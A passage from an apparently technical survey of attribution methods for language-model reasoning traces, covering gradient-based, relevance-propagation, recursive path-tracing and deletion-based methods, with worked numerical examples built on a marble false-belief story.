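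Sundararajan and colleagues use a black picture as the baseline for images, but text has no obvious counterpart. For text they recommend a vector of zeros, arguing that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, though they acknowledge that no real text corresponds to it. Studies of reasoning traces have used the embedding of a padding token or the average embedding of the trace. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) analyses a version that averages over many baselines. The scores from this version add up to the target's value at the input minus its average over the baselines. Even with a natural baseline, the points between it and the input are embedding mixtures that never occurred in training.

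A baseline can also be another sentence. If the baseline changes x2 from "Sally leaves the room" to "Sally cleans the room" and keeps the rest of the story, every other word has e_i − e′_i = 0 and scores zero. "Leaves" therefore gets all the credit, which equals the difference that Sally's absence makes to the target. This addresses grounding much more directly than a baseline of zeros, but it only works when the two sentences have the same number of tokens.

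Low scores still need careful interpretation when a conclusion requires two facts together. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of 0 for both. Along the straight path from the baseline to the inputs, the first input is always smaller, so it receives all the credit and the second receives none. Yet setting the second input to zero would also reduce the output to zero. The Shapley value, a rule from economics for sharing costs, would give each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective.

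### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) avoids the many passes of integrated gradients. It starts with the output score, calls it relevance, and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn until it reaches the tokens. In a linear layer, each input receives a share in proportion to what it contributed:

R_i = Σ_j (x_i w_ij / Σ_k x_k w_kj) R_j

Here x_i is the value of input i, w_ij is its weight towards output j, and R_j is the relevance of that output. If two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to an output with a relevance of 8, they receive relevance of 6 and 2. The rule is meant to keep total relevance the same from layer to layer, a property called conservation. Because the rule divides up actual values instead of measuring a slope at one point, a flat curve does not automatically reduce relevance to zero.

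Relevance propagation needs extra rules for transformers. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) found that gradient times input breaks conservation in the attention heads and in layer normalisation, which rescales each vector. Its remedy, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights and scaling factors as constants, so relevance passes only through the value vectors. Like the value-weighted measures of Ferrando and colleagues, CP-LRP leaves out the words that determine where a head attends.

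*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) includes the words that direct attention. An attention head multiplies weights by values, and AttnLRP assigns half the relevance of the product to each factor. It then passes the weights' half back through the softmax to the queries and keys that produced them. In the marble story, "Sally" could now receive credit for directing a head to "basket" instead of "box". According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), software can compute AttnLRP as gradient times input by changing only the backward rules for products, normalisation and activation functions, so it needs about as much compute as an ordinary backward pass.

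*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that splitting relevance equally between two factors makes the scores depend on the order of multiplication, even when the function is the same. Its example is the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network first multiplies 2 by 3, the 6 and the 4 each receive 12. The 6's share is then split equally between the 2 and the 3, so the final scores are 6, 6 and 12. If the network first multiplies 3 by 4, the scores are 12, 6 and 6. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives each number 8 in both cases, because it uses only the function's slopes.

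The softmax rule causes a separate problem. If a_i is the attention weight that comes from the score z_i, the rule is

R(z_i) = z_i (R(a_i) − a_i Σ_k R(a_k))

Consider two tokens with attention scores of 2 and 0, whose weights are 0.88 and 0.12. If the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the second has none, the scores receive 2 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.24 and 0. The remaining three quarters or so of the relevance goes to the constant term of the linear approximation behind the rule. The loss can also be large in practice. In tests on models that process images, *HiLRP* (2026) found that AttnLRP's treatment of attention kept 0.29 of the relevance, while holding the attention weights fixed kept 0.82.

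You et al. also compared both methods with the effect of removing single tokens, using BERT on two sets of film reviews. The simpler method, CP-LRP, agreed better with those effects, and fixing the attention weights helped most in the middle and late layers. In early layers, AttnLRP's fuller propagation could be better. These results come from a classifier, so they do not show which rule suits a model that writes long traces, but they cast doubt on the assumption that a rule covering more of the network gives more accurate scores.

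### DeltaTrace

DeltaTrace, from October 2026, replaces the tangent slope of a curve with the secant slope, the slope of the straight line between two points on it. In the worked example, the points are z = −2 and z = 4, so the secant slope is (0.982 − 0.119) / 6, or 0.144. Multiplying this slope by the change of 6 in z gives the real drop of 0.86, whatever the shape of the curve between the points.

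Finding the two points requires two runs of the model. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DELTATRACE*, first run it on the original prompt. In the second run they replace the prompt tokens that they want to score with the token that normally marks the end of a text. Both runs read the same recorded response, and the target is the total log-probability of a chosen part of it, which can be one step or the whole response. A single backward pass then carries secant slopes from the target back to the embeddings. The score of a token is

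A_i = m_i · (e_i − e′_i)

where m_i is the vector of slopes that arrives at the token and e′_i is the embedding of the replacement. The scores add up to the measured change in log-probability. They have signs, so a positive score marks support and a negative one marks opposition, and a sentence's score is the sum over its words.

Several quantities can change together between the two runs, mainly in attention. Suppose an attention weight rises from 0.2 in the masked run to 0.6 in the original, while the value it multiplies rises from 1 to 2. Their product rises from 0.2 to 1.2, a change of 1. Slopes taken at the original point would assign 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 to the value and 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 to the weight, for a total of 1.4. Liang and colleagues instead use the averages of the two runs. They multiply the value's change by the mean weight of 0.4, which gives 0.4, and the weight's change by the mean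 value of 1.5, which gives 0.6, for a total of 1. A similar rule for the softmax accounts for how a higher weight on one token lowers the weights on the others.

Different sets of shares can add up to the same exact total. For 2 × 3 × 4, with all three numbers at zero in the second run, the averaging rule gives shares of 6, 6 and 12 or 12, 6 and 6, depending on the order of multiplication. The equal split is a reasonable convention, but shares from other conventions would also add up to the total.

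The scores also divide the effect of masking all the chosen tokens together. If the story stated twice that the marble is in the basket, masking both sentences might lower the log-probability of "basket" by 2. DeltaTrace could then assign about 1 to each sentence, even though masking either one alone would change little. To study only x2, one could mask it alone, but the two forward runs would already give its total effect, and the backward pass would only divide that effect among its words. The method is most useful when there are many sources to compare. In deletion tests on two Qwen models, it did better than earlier methods on most tasks.

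### An influence matrix between steps

The methods above were mostly built to trace an output to its input. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, use gradients to connect the sentences of a trace with one another. For an earlier step s_i and a later step s_j, the influence is

I(s_i, s_j) = ‖ ∂(Σ_{t∈s_j} P_t) / ∂E(s_i) ‖_F

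P_t is the probability of token t, and E(s_i) is a table with one row for the embedding of each token in s_i. The subscript F denotes the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of the gradient table. One backward pass per target step fills a whole row of the matrix. The same formula would work for an input span, with the embeddings of x2 in place of those of s_i.

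The norm removes the sign, so the matrix would show that s2 affects the answer but not in which direction. If a word in s_i makes one word of s_j more likely and another less likely, the two effects partly cancel in the sum of probabilities, before the norm is taken. The formula also doesn't correct for sentence length. If each token's gradient has a norm of 0.1, a source sentence of four tokens scores 0.2 and one of sixteen tokens scores 0.4.

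Adding probabilities instead of log-probabilities makes uncertain words count more. A word's probability p changes with its own logit at a rate of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.02 when p is 0.98. A word such as "basket" at the end of s3 would therefore add almost nothing to the score if the model gave it a probability near 1, even if that probability depended heavily on s1.

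Nikankin and colleagues use the matrix to rank steps in a search for a small set that still leads to the right answer. Gradient times input and integrated gradients with five points led to sets of similar size, so they kept the plain gradient, which takes less compute. This is only limited evidence for the individual scores, because the search retests the model after each removal and reverses removals that do harm. A wrong score can therefore make the final set longer without making it fail.

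### Step-Saliency

Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*, combine gradients with attention weights. Their method, Step-Saliency, starts from the loss L_t = −log P(token t) and gives each earlier token k a score in every layer:

I(t, k) = (1/H) Σ_h | A_h(t, k) · ∂L_t / ∂A_h(t, k) |

A_h(t, k) is the weight that head h places on token k, and H is the number of heads. Each product estimates how much the loss would change if that weight were zero. Xu and colleagues take absolute values so that positive and negative effects do not cancel across tokens, and they acknowledge that this hides suppression. They divide each token t's scores by their total so that the scores add up to about 1. For each pair of steps, they then average the scores over all pairs of tokens from the two steps to measure how strongly the later step depends on the earlier one.

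They compared correct and incorrect responses to the same problems, dividing each into the question, the thinking and a closing summary that gives the answer. Two patterns were typical of the incorrect ones:

- Shallow lock-in: in the early layers, the scores concentrate on the current step and its neighbours, and the question and the first steps receive very little.
- Deep decay: in the late layers, the summary loses its connection to most of the thinking and depends mainly on itself and the last few steps. Correct responses show some of this decay too, but it is slower.

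Length may explain part of the difference. The scores for each token always add up to 1, so each earlier token gets a smaller average share in a longer trace. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* reports that incorrect traces tend to be longer than correct ones for the same problem. Dividing by the total also gives every word of the later step equal influence on the map, so a word with a probability of 0.999, whose gradients are tiny, counts as much as a word the model was unsure about. The influence matrix of Nikankin and colleagues has the opposite bias.

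Xu and colleagues then tried to correct both patterns while the model was writing. In early layers, they raised the attention to earlier context whenever it fell below a minimum share. In late layers, they averaged the value vectors of the step just finished and added a small multiple of the average to the first token of the next step. Accuracy improved on all five reasoning models they tested, with the largest gains on competition problems. This suggests that a weak connection to earlier text contributes to errors. It does not validate individual scores in the map, because the correction acts on attention and value vectors and does not use the gradients.

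### Attribution strength and direction consistency

The segment-level study measures how each part of a trace affects the probability of the correct answer. It rejects the idea of leaving out one segment at a time, because the later text often still contains what the model needs. Instead it computes integrated gradients with a padding token as the baseline and combines the scores of the N tokens in a segment S into two numbers:

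Strength(S) = Σ |IG(token)| / √N

Consistency(S) = |Σ IG(token)| / Σ |IG(token)|

A segment of four tokens with scores of 0.3, 0.1, −0.2 and 0 has a strength of 0.6/2 = 0.3 and a consistency of 0.2/0.6, or about 0.33. Consistency is 1 when all the scores have the same sign and 0 when they cancel completely. It keeps some of the information that absolute values discard, but it does not show whether the segment as a whole supports or opposes the answer.

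In traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 30% to 40% of the segments accounted for 80% of the total strength. The study treats a segment as important if it is strong but not too consistent. Its reasoning is that segments with only positive scores often just explain an answer already found, and segments with only negative scores are often serious mistakes, while a mixture suggests that the model was weighing possibilities. A language model judged that 49% of the unimportant segments were thoughts that break off, compared with 26% of the important ones. Training models only on the important segments improved accuracy by up to 4.7% and shortened the output by up to 18%.

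These results support using the two numbers to filter training data, but the numbers are less suitable for deciding which steps an answer depends on. If every word of s3 ("So Sally still thinks it is in the basket") supports the answer, s3 has a consistency of 1, and the filter would discard it even though it states the conclusion.

Both formulas also favour long segments. If every token has a score of 0.01 in absolute value, a segment of twenty tokens has a strength of 0.045 and a segment of five has 0.022. Consistency tends to fall with length, because a longer segment has more chances to contain scores of opposite sign, and a single token always has a consistency of 1. At the chosen threshold, the important segments made up about 33% of the segments but 45% of the tokens, so they were longer than average, and the formulas may account for part of that difference.

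### Gradients stop at sampled words

All these scores describe one fixed text. When the model wrote s1, it sampled each token from a distribution, and sampling has no usable gradient. A tiny change to the embedding of "basket" in x1 would slightly shift the probabilities for s1, but the recorded word would stay "basket". Always picking the most likely token has no usable gradient either, because the choice stays constant until it jumps to another token.

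A gradient from x1 to s3 therefore includes influence that passes through the model's internal vectors, such as those at the positions of s1. It leaves out x1's influence on which words appear in s1, so these methods estimate direct effects. The segment-level study describes integrated gradients as also covering indirect influence, but this is true only of influence through internal vectors.

Reinforcement learning offers a way around the break. If R is 1 when a rollout ends in "basket" and 0 otherwise, the gradient of its average is

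∇E[R] = E[R · Σ_t ∇ log P(token t | earlier text)]

The right-hand side needs only the gradients of log-probabilities, which exist for every sampled text, so the estimate includes the prompt's effect on word choice. The estimate takes many rollouts because the terms vary widely between them. It also describes the average over everything the model might have written, so it cannot explain a particular sentence in a given trace.

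## Tracing influence through the reasoning back to the input

One-pass methods estimate direct effects, so they attribute the final answer mostly to the text just before it, such as s3 in the marble story. But someone who asks why the model answered "basket" usually wants to know which parts of the story led to that answer. Recursive methods therefore attribute the answer to the reasoning steps, attribute those steps to earlier text, and continue until they reach the prompt.

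### How reasoning absorbs attribution

Pan and colleagues demonstrated the problem on RULER, a benchmark of synthetic tasks with long prompts. The prompt in their task scatters assignments such as X1 = V and X2 = X1 through irrelevant text, and the model has to follow the chain. Qwen3-8B solved the same example once by answering directly and once after reasoning in text. The input received about 19% of the attribution for the direct answer but only 7% after reasoning. Recovery, the percentage of relevant input tokens that rank among the top 10% of all input tokens by attribution, fell from 26% to 9%.

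The falling share partly reflects the length of the trace. Recovery is more informative because it compares input tokens only with each other, and its fall suggests that the little credit left on the input also went to less relevant words. All four figures come from one example, so they illustrate the effect but do not estimate its typical size. The paper also gives different attribution methods for that example in its main text and appendix.

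*Tokengeist* measured how often averaged attention, applied once, finds the message in which a piece of information first appeared, using thousands of examples from conversations between users and AI agents. In one set of conversations, this method found 65% of sources that were one link from the target and at most four messages away. When other messages had passed the information on, so that the source was just as close but two or three links away, it found only 30%. Absorption is therefore not just a side effect of distance. Distance had a similar effect, since the method found only 32% of one-link sources that were ten or more messages back.

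### Multiplying along paths

Suppose a one-pass method gives the following shares for the marble story. The numbers are made up.

| Text to explain | Where its credit goes |
|---|---|
| Answer | s3 0.7, s2 0.2, x1 0.1 |
| s3 | s2 0.5, s1 0.4, x2 0.1 |
| s2 | x2 0.5, x3 0.5 |
| s1 | x1 1.0 |

In the row for the answer, x2 ("Sally leaves the room") and x3 ("Anne moves the marble to the box") receive no attribution. These are the story's two state changes, the events that alter what is true or what a character knows. Anyone who looked only at that row might conclude that the model ignored them, even though s2 depends only on them.

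To trace the answer back to the prompt, we multiply the shares along each path and add the products. Two paths lead to x1. The direct path contributes 0.1, and the path through s3 and s1 contributes 0.7 × 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.28, for a total of 0.38. Three paths lead to x2. The path through s3 alone contributes 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, the path through s3 and s2 contributes 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.175, and the path through s2 alone contributes 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, for a total of 0.345. The two paths to x3 both go through s2 and add up to 0.275.

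| Paths included | x1 | x2 | x3 | Credit still on the steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct links only | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| At most one step in between | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| All paths | 0.38 | 0.345 | 0.275 | 0 |

A trace of 144 sentences has far too many paths to list, but matrix algebra can add them up. Let A be a table with one row for each piece of text to explain and one column for each possible source. The entries of A² then sum over all paths with one intermediate piece of text, those of A³ over all paths with two, and so on. The total is

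Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. The sum has an end because every link leads to earlier text, so no path can go round in a circle. A program can get the same result by working backwards from the answer and passing each step's accumulated credit on to its sources. In the example, s2 receives 0.2 from the answer and 0.35 from s3, so it passes on 0.55. That number is useful in itself, because it shows that more than half of the answer's credit passes through s2, while the direct link suggests only 0.2.

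Gradients stop at sampled words, but recursion can also trace influence past them. One score measures how the words of sentence s3 affected the answer, and another measures what made the model likely to write those words. Multiplying the two scores links the answer to the text before s3, but only estimates the total effect.

### FlashTrace

FlashTrace is the method that Pan and colleagues built to undo absorption. It first attributes the answer to all earlier tokens, using the proximity measure from Information Flow Routes. The score w of each reasoning token then becomes its weight in the next hop. There, the method adds up the vectors of all the reasoning tokens in proportion to these weights and attributes the sum to earlier text in one pass. The final score of an input token x is

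score(x) = w₀(x) + ρ₀ w₁(x) + ρ₀ρ₁ w₂(x) + …

where w₀ is the score from the first pass, w₁ is the score from the first recursive hop, and ρ₀ is the share of the first pass that went to the reasoning. In the marble story, ρ₀ is 0.9. If the weighted sum behaved exactly like an average of the rows for s3 and s2, the next hop would give x2 a score of 0.19 and x3 a score of 0.11. Multiplying these by 0.9 gives the 0.17 and 0.10 in the middle row of the table.

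Pan and colleagues use a single recursive hop in their main experiments. In the marble story, one hop would leave 0.63 of the credit on the reasoning steps and rank x2 first, whereas summing over all paths ranks x1 first. One hop may do better on real traces, where many steps restate facts directly from the prompt.

The evidence that the recursion helps is mixed. On MoreHopQA, whose questions require several facts in sequence, the deletion score (lower is better) was 0.127 without recursion, 0.128 with one hop and 0.133 with three. A related score that also accounts for the size of the attributions improved only slightly with one hop, from 0.209 to 0.205, though the paper describes this as a significant improvement. On RULER chains with ten links, FlashTrace recovered 51% of the relevant tokens, compared with 16% for Information Flow Routes. However, the two methods also differ in how they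 combine the tokens of the target, so the gain may not come from recursion.

Adding up the vectors loses some detail. A slower version that traces every reasoning token separately scored 0.116 on the same deletion test, compared with 0.128 for FlashTrace, but took 11.2 seconds per example instead of 0.72. Pan and colleagues note that opposing vectors could cancel in the sum. They also found that FlashTrace spreads credit thinly when the evidence is scattered over many tokens, and they advise treating its scores then as a rough guide to where the evidence is.

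### CAGE

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, December 2025) presents CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations), which can start from any one-pass method. CAGE first scores the influence of every earlier sentence on each sentence the model wrote. It then sets negative scores to zero, divides each row by its total and applies the matrix formula, which sums out the intermediate sentences. To explain several output sentences at once, it adds up the corresponding rows of Y.

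In one test, Walker and Ewetz inserted the words "Unrelated sentence." among the real sentences in short mathematics problems. They measured coverage, the fraction of real sentences whose score is between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share. They compared CAGE with five one-pass methods on four Llama and Qwen models, and CAGE had better coverage in 17 of the 20 comparisons. The gains were largest for methods that mask or replace sentences. With masking on Qwen3-4B, for example, coverage rose from 0.19 to 0.44, but with integrated gradients on Llama 3 8B it fell from 0.160 to 0.151.

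Coverage is a flawed measure, though, because it rewards spreading credit evenly, even when some of the credit goes to unrelated sentences. In an example from the paper, real and unrelated sentences alternate. If there were five real sentences and four unrelated ones, a method that scored all nine equally would give each 0.11. That is above the lower limit of 0.10, so the method would have perfect coverage without distinguishing real sentences from unrelated ones. Summing over many paths tends to even out the scores, which could explain part of CAGE's gain in coverage. CAGE also did better in deletion tests, where equal scores would give no such advantage.

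### VTRACE and FlowTracer

VTRACE, which *Tracing the Evidence* introduced in September 2026 for models that reason about images, sums over all paths between single tokens. It multiplies in a factor γ for every link:

R = γŴ + γ²Ŵ² + γ³Ŵ³ + … = (I − γŴ)⁻¹ − I

Ŵ is the table of direct scores divided by its largest entry, so a token's shares from its sources need not add up to 1. A γ below 1 gives shorter paths more weight. In the marble story, keeping the shares from the first table and setting γ to 0.5 would raise x1's share of the prompt's credit from 38% to 43%, because one of x1's paths is a direct link.

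The number of paths can matter, as in an example with a picture of a police officer. The officer's cap was important for the answer, but direct attribution ranked it 164th among 176 image patches. Following only the strongest path raised it to 51st, and adding up all paths raised it to 2nd. No single path was strong because words such as "wearing" and "badge" each carried a little of the evidence.

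Removing recursion from VTRACE worsened its deletion score from 0.187 to 0.273. Removing it from FlashTrace hardly changed that method's score, but the two methods use different direct scores, models and tasks, so the comparison does not show when recursion is worth using.

VTRACE also multiplies each token's outgoing credit by one plus the credit that flows into it from earlier tokens. This counts paths that pass through a token as well as paths that start there. A word near the end of the prompt can receive credit from more earlier tokens, so this factor may favour it over an equally important word near the beginning.

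FlowTracer, also from 2026, treats influence as a flow through a network. According to *Tracing the Evidence*, it builds the network from attention, gives each link a capacity and assigns more weight to links that can reach the target. The flow into each intermediate token must equal the flow out, so a sentence that no later text uses would get no credit, even if it attended strongly to the prompt. FlowTracer's developers use the resulting token scores as feedback for reinforcement learning.

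### Tokengeist

Tokengeist (July 2026) applies attribution recursively to the turns (single messages or tool results) in conversations with AI agents. In one conversation, an airline's agent tells a customer that travel insurance will provide a full refund. One-pass attribution points to the turn just before, which confirms the cancellation but doesn't mention insurance. Tokengeist traces the statement to an earlier message in which the agent decided that the customer was eligible, and from there to the customer's health reason and a tool result that lists the insurance.

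At each hop, Tokengeist scores all earlier sentences with a one-pass method and gives each turn the score of its highest-scoring sentence. It then selects up to three turns. If a selected turn comes from the user or the system prompt, the search stops there. If it is a tool result, the search moves to the message that called the tool. If the agent wrote it, Tokengeist attributes that whole message next. Finally, it drops links scoring below 85% of the strongest link from the same turn. Unlike CAGE, it returns a graph of links and does not multiply scores along them.

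The benchmark contains 3,970 target passages from 685 conversations. Source recall is the percentage of original sources that a method reaches. With averaged attention, recursion raised source recall from 11–38% to 82–94% across four models and two sets of conversations. The fixed jump from a tool result to its call contributed little of this gain in the longer conversations.

But the benchmark measures whether a method finds where information came from, and the model may not have used that source. Language models produced the reference graphs, and *Tokengeist* acknowledges that these graphs do not represent a model's internal causes. A scorer that only compares the wording of passages also improved, from 58.5% to 80.7% in one set of conversations and from 39.8% to 76.5% in the other. This scorer has no information about the model's computation, so a method can achieve high source recall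 without it. Averaged attention was much better than this scorer at identifying the links between turns.

In most experiments, the attention weights came from a model that had not written the conversation. The team therefore had two of the models regenerate the agent's messages and attribute their own text. Recursion still helped, but this test covered only passages for which the model had reproduced the whole chain of sources.

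### When influence does not multiply

Path products assume that whatever the answer uses from a step came from that step's sources in the same proportions as the step as a whole. This can fail when a sentence contains several pieces of information. In s3, the word "still" depends on s2, while "basket" comes mostly from s1. Suppose the answer uses only "basket", which depends 0.9 on s1 and 0.1 on s2. Then 0.63 of the answer's credit should pass through s3 to s1, instead of 0.28. The total for x1 would rise from 0.38 to 0.73, and x2 and x3 would get 0.135 each.

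FlashTrace is less prone to this problem because it gives each reasoning token its own weight, so "basket" could count for more than "still" in the next hop. CAGE, as Walker and Ewetz tested it, works with whole sentences, so it cannot make this distinction.

A more basic objection is that a score for s3 measures how likely the model was to write that exact sentence. Without s2, the model might drop "still" and write "So Sally thinks it is in the basket." The original s3 would be much less likely, and the answer would be the same, but multiplying 0.7 by 0.5 would credit s2 with 0.35 of the answer through s3. To know whether s2 mattered, we would need to know what the model would have written without it, and no score for the recorded sentence provides that information.

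Walker and Ewetz present CAGE as an abstraction for tracing influence and do not claim that it matches the model's internal computation. They point out that integrated gradients and other accepted methods also rely on linear approximations. But integrated gradients has a check that CAGE lacks, because its scores must add up to a measured change in the target. The shares in CAGE add up to 1 by construction, whether or not they are right. The deletion tests for FlashTrace, CAGE and VTRACE don't provide such a check either. They all measure the probability of the recorded response, so they cannot show whether the model would have reasoned differently with a different prompt.

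### Signs and errors

Setting negative scores to zero, as CAGE does, discards all negative influence. Suppose a sentence about the box makes "basket" less likely, and a later sentence, "Wait, Sally didn't see that", weakens its effect. The later sentence supports the answer through two negative links, whose product is positive. CAGE would delete both links and assign this path a score of zero, even if the direct scores came from a method with signed scores, such as DeltaTrace.

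Walker and Ewetz defend discarding negative scores and dividing by row totals on practical grounds. When they did neither, signs flipped along the paths and some values became huge. On MoreHopQA with Qwen3-8B, scores from masking sentences gave a deletion result of 0.186 with both rules and 0.214 with neither (lower is better). For another direct method, which combines attention with integrated gradients, dropping only the division slightly improved the result, from 0.351 to 0.346, so the rules do not always make the calculation more accurate.

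Mistakes in the direct scores also spread. If a method wrongly gives s2 a share of 0.7 in s3 and s1 only 0.2, the total for x1 falls from 0.38 to 0.24, while x2 rises to 0.415 and x3 to 0.345. This one wrong row moves x1 from first place to last, although the other three rows are correct. Errors can compound over many hops. If each hop sends 90% of the credit to the right sources and later hops never return misplaced credit to them, only 59% is in the right place after five hops.

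Tokengeist's results fit this pattern. In the longer conversations, averaged attention scored 18.8 for correct links in one pass, and AttnTrace scored 11.8. With recursion, the scores rose to 52.5 and 20.8, so the method with better direct scores gained far more. Pan and colleagues likewise suspect that accumulating noise kept extra hops from helping FlashTrace.

### Steps that nothing supports

Recursion assumes that every step has a source. Suppose s2 reads "Anne moved it to the box while Sally was at school". The story never mentions a school, so that detail must come from the model's training or from chance in sampling. A one-pass method will still give x2 and x3 some score for those words, perhaps 0.02 and 0.01. Dividing by the row total turns these into 0.67 and 0.33, the same values that scores of 2 and 1 would give. CAGE would then trace the invented detail to the story, with no sign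 of the error.

Tokengeist would have the same problem. The method compares each link only with the strongest link from the same turn, so it always keeps the strongest one, however weak. An invented refund policy would therefore still get a source, even though *Tokengeist* classifies unsupported inventions as untraceable and its reference graphs give them no source.

Recursion is much more useful for errors that originate in the text. In one conversation, the agent gave an appointment's end time as 2:00 PM, although a tool result contained 2:00 AM. Tracing the wrong time back leads to that result, so a person can see where the error arose. For hallucinated passages in general, recursion with averaged attention raised the score for finding the source from 0.16 to 0.66 out of 1.

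One remedy for invented steps would be to leave part of a step's credit unexplained. If only a tenth of s2 came from the story, x2 and x3 would each get 0.05 of s2's credit and the other 0.9 would stay at s2. Multiplying along the paths would give x1 0.38, x2 about 0.10 and x3 about 0.03, and half of the answer's credit would end at the invented step. The unexplained share could depend on how much less likely s2 becomes when the whole story is masked. VTRACE already makes a similar measurement by masking all image tokens, all text tokens or both, but uses it only to balance images against text.

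A large unexplained share would not prove that a step is wrong. When a model solving a geometry problem recalls that the area of a circle is πr², the formula comes from training and isn't in the prompt. CAGE would still have to trace it to the prompt, probably to the word "circle", which led the model to recall the formula but is not evidence that the formula is correct.

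## Removing or masking a sentence

The simplest way to find out whether a sentence depends on an earlier one is to remove the earlier one and run the model again on the remaining text. This avoids the approximations behind gradients and path products. But the result depends on the content of that text and on whether it still resembles something the model might have written.

### Leave-one-out

Leave-one-out removal deletes one span, keeps all other text fixed and measures the change in a target. In the marble story, the effect of s1 ("Sally put the marble in the basket") on s3 is

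log P(s3 | x, s1, s2) − log P(s3 | x, s2)

A positive score means that s1 made s3 more likely. The score measures a direct effect because s2 stays unchanged. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) warns that a grounded statement can therefore look ungrounded. For example, a person's age can look ungrounded if the model worked it out from a birth year it had already repeated.

Scoring n spans takes n + 1 forward passes, including one on the full text. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) reduces the computation with several shortcuts. It reuses the vectors computed before the deleted span, which don't depend on later text, and this saves about half the work. It removes whole paragraphs first, then scores single sentences only in the paragraphs that matter. It also uses a smaller model from the same family, whose scores correlate strongly with the large model's. Together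 these shortcuts can make the calculation more than 300 times faster. Using a smaller model is the riskiest shortcut for reasoning traces, because its scores measure how the text affects the smaller model's output, and the large model may have relied on something else.

### ContextCite

ContextCite removes many sentences at once. As in the training of AT2, it drops each sentence with probability one half in every run and records the probability p of the original response. It converts p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which have no upper or lower limit and therefore suit a linear equation better:

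log-odds ≈ b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Here z_i is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if not, and the weight w_i is the sentence's score. ContextCite fits the weights with LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Ordinary regression would need at least 99 runs to determine 98 weights and a constant. LASSO can work with fewer because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. The same runs can also be used to score every sentence of the response.

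A ContextCite weight estimates the average effect of a sentence when about half of the other sentences are missing, while a leave-one-out score measures its effect when all of them are present.

Ferrao, Basar and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Counts?*, applied ContextCite to reasoning traces, with the steps as the context and the final answer as the target. They used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on school mathematics problems in five languages. In every language, the step just before the answer most often had the highest score. This is unsurprising for a direct effect, since that step usually contains the final calculation. The finding means very little for Bengali, because the model wrote only 1.04 steps on average, so the last step was usually the only one.

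In English, scores rose more steeply towards the end of the trace when the answer was wrong than when it was right (slopes of 6.54 and 5.24). Ferrao and colleagues suggest that the model may rely too heavily on a faulty last step. But the slopes in French and Chinese were slightly lower for wrong answers, and the English analysis excluded 46% of responses because they did not follow the required format.

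### AttriCoT

AttriCoT, which Wei and colleagues published in June 2026, scores the influence of every input span and every step on every later step. It divides the prompt into S units and the output into T units, which include the parts of the final answer. Each output unit y_t has a structural equation, which is meant to predict how its log-probability would change if someone intervened on the earlier text:

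L(y_t) = Σ_s α_{s,t} · present(x_s) + Σ_{τ<t} β_{τ,t} · present(y_τ) + γ_t + u_t

L is the mean log-probability of the unit's tokens, and "present" is 1 if a unit is in the text and 0 otherwise. The constant γ_t is the predicted value when all earlier text is missing, and u_t stands for everything the equation leaves out. The α coefficients form table A, which links the input to each step, and the β coefficients form table B, which links steps to later steps.

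AttriCoT estimates the coefficients by deleting each unit in turn. A single forward pass on the marble story without x1 gives new log-probabilities for s1, s2, s3 and the answer, so it fills a whole row of table A. With the question as a fourth input unit, the story needs eight passes with one unit deleted and one pass on the full text. A prompt of 10 units and an output of 100 would need 111 passes to produce 5,950 scores. The number of passes grows in proportion to the number of units, while the number of pairs to score grows much faster.

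Wei and colleagues fit the equations by regression. With the default settings, there is exactly one informative deletion for each coefficient, so every coefficient equals the corresponding leave-one-out score. The regression can change the scores only if AttriCoT also deletes several units together.

Their units are larger than sentences. They split each trace at blank lines, then merge neighbouring pieces until at most 100 remain, because testing the scores takes far more compute than calculating them. A score in table B may therefore describe the link between two groups of paragraphs.

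### The input ratio

Wei and colleagues use the two tables to estimate how much the model draws on the prompt at different points in a trace. For each output unit, the input ratio is the average size of the input's scores divided by the average size of the scores of all earlier text, including the input. Suppose three input spans have scores of 0.02, 0.06 and 0.04 for s3, while s1 and s2 have scores of 0.08 and 0.30. The input scores average 0.04 and all five scores average 0.10, so the ratio is 0.4.

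In four reasoning models, the ratio was high at the start of the output, fell gradually, and rose again to a peak about 50% to 80% of the way through. The peak came later on harder problems. Wei and colleagues suggest that the model first processes the question, then builds on its own reasoning, and finally returns to the question to check its answer. They present this as an interpretation that needs further work.

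Part of the pattern follows from the formula. The first output unit has only the input before it, so its ratio is always 1. The later rise could occur even if the model never returned to the question. Wei and colleagues found that a step's influence drops quickly over the next few steps and then levels off, so a long trace contains many earlier steps with small scores. These small scores lower the overall average, which raises the ratio.

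Suppose that three input spans always score 0.05 each, the five most recent steps score 0.2 each and all older steps score 0.02. The results are:

| Output unit | Earlier steps | Input ratio | Input's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 6th | 5 | 0.35 | 13% |
| 51st | 50 | 1.29 | 7% |

In this example, the ratio falls and rises again even though the input's scores never change. The input's share of the total, which Wei and colleagues call the input fraction, keeps falling. In their data, the input fraction followed a similar pattern to the ratio, though less clearly, which is some evidence that models do return to the question. The example also doesn't explain why the ratio declines after its peak, since adding more old steps would push it up further.

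### Attention suppression

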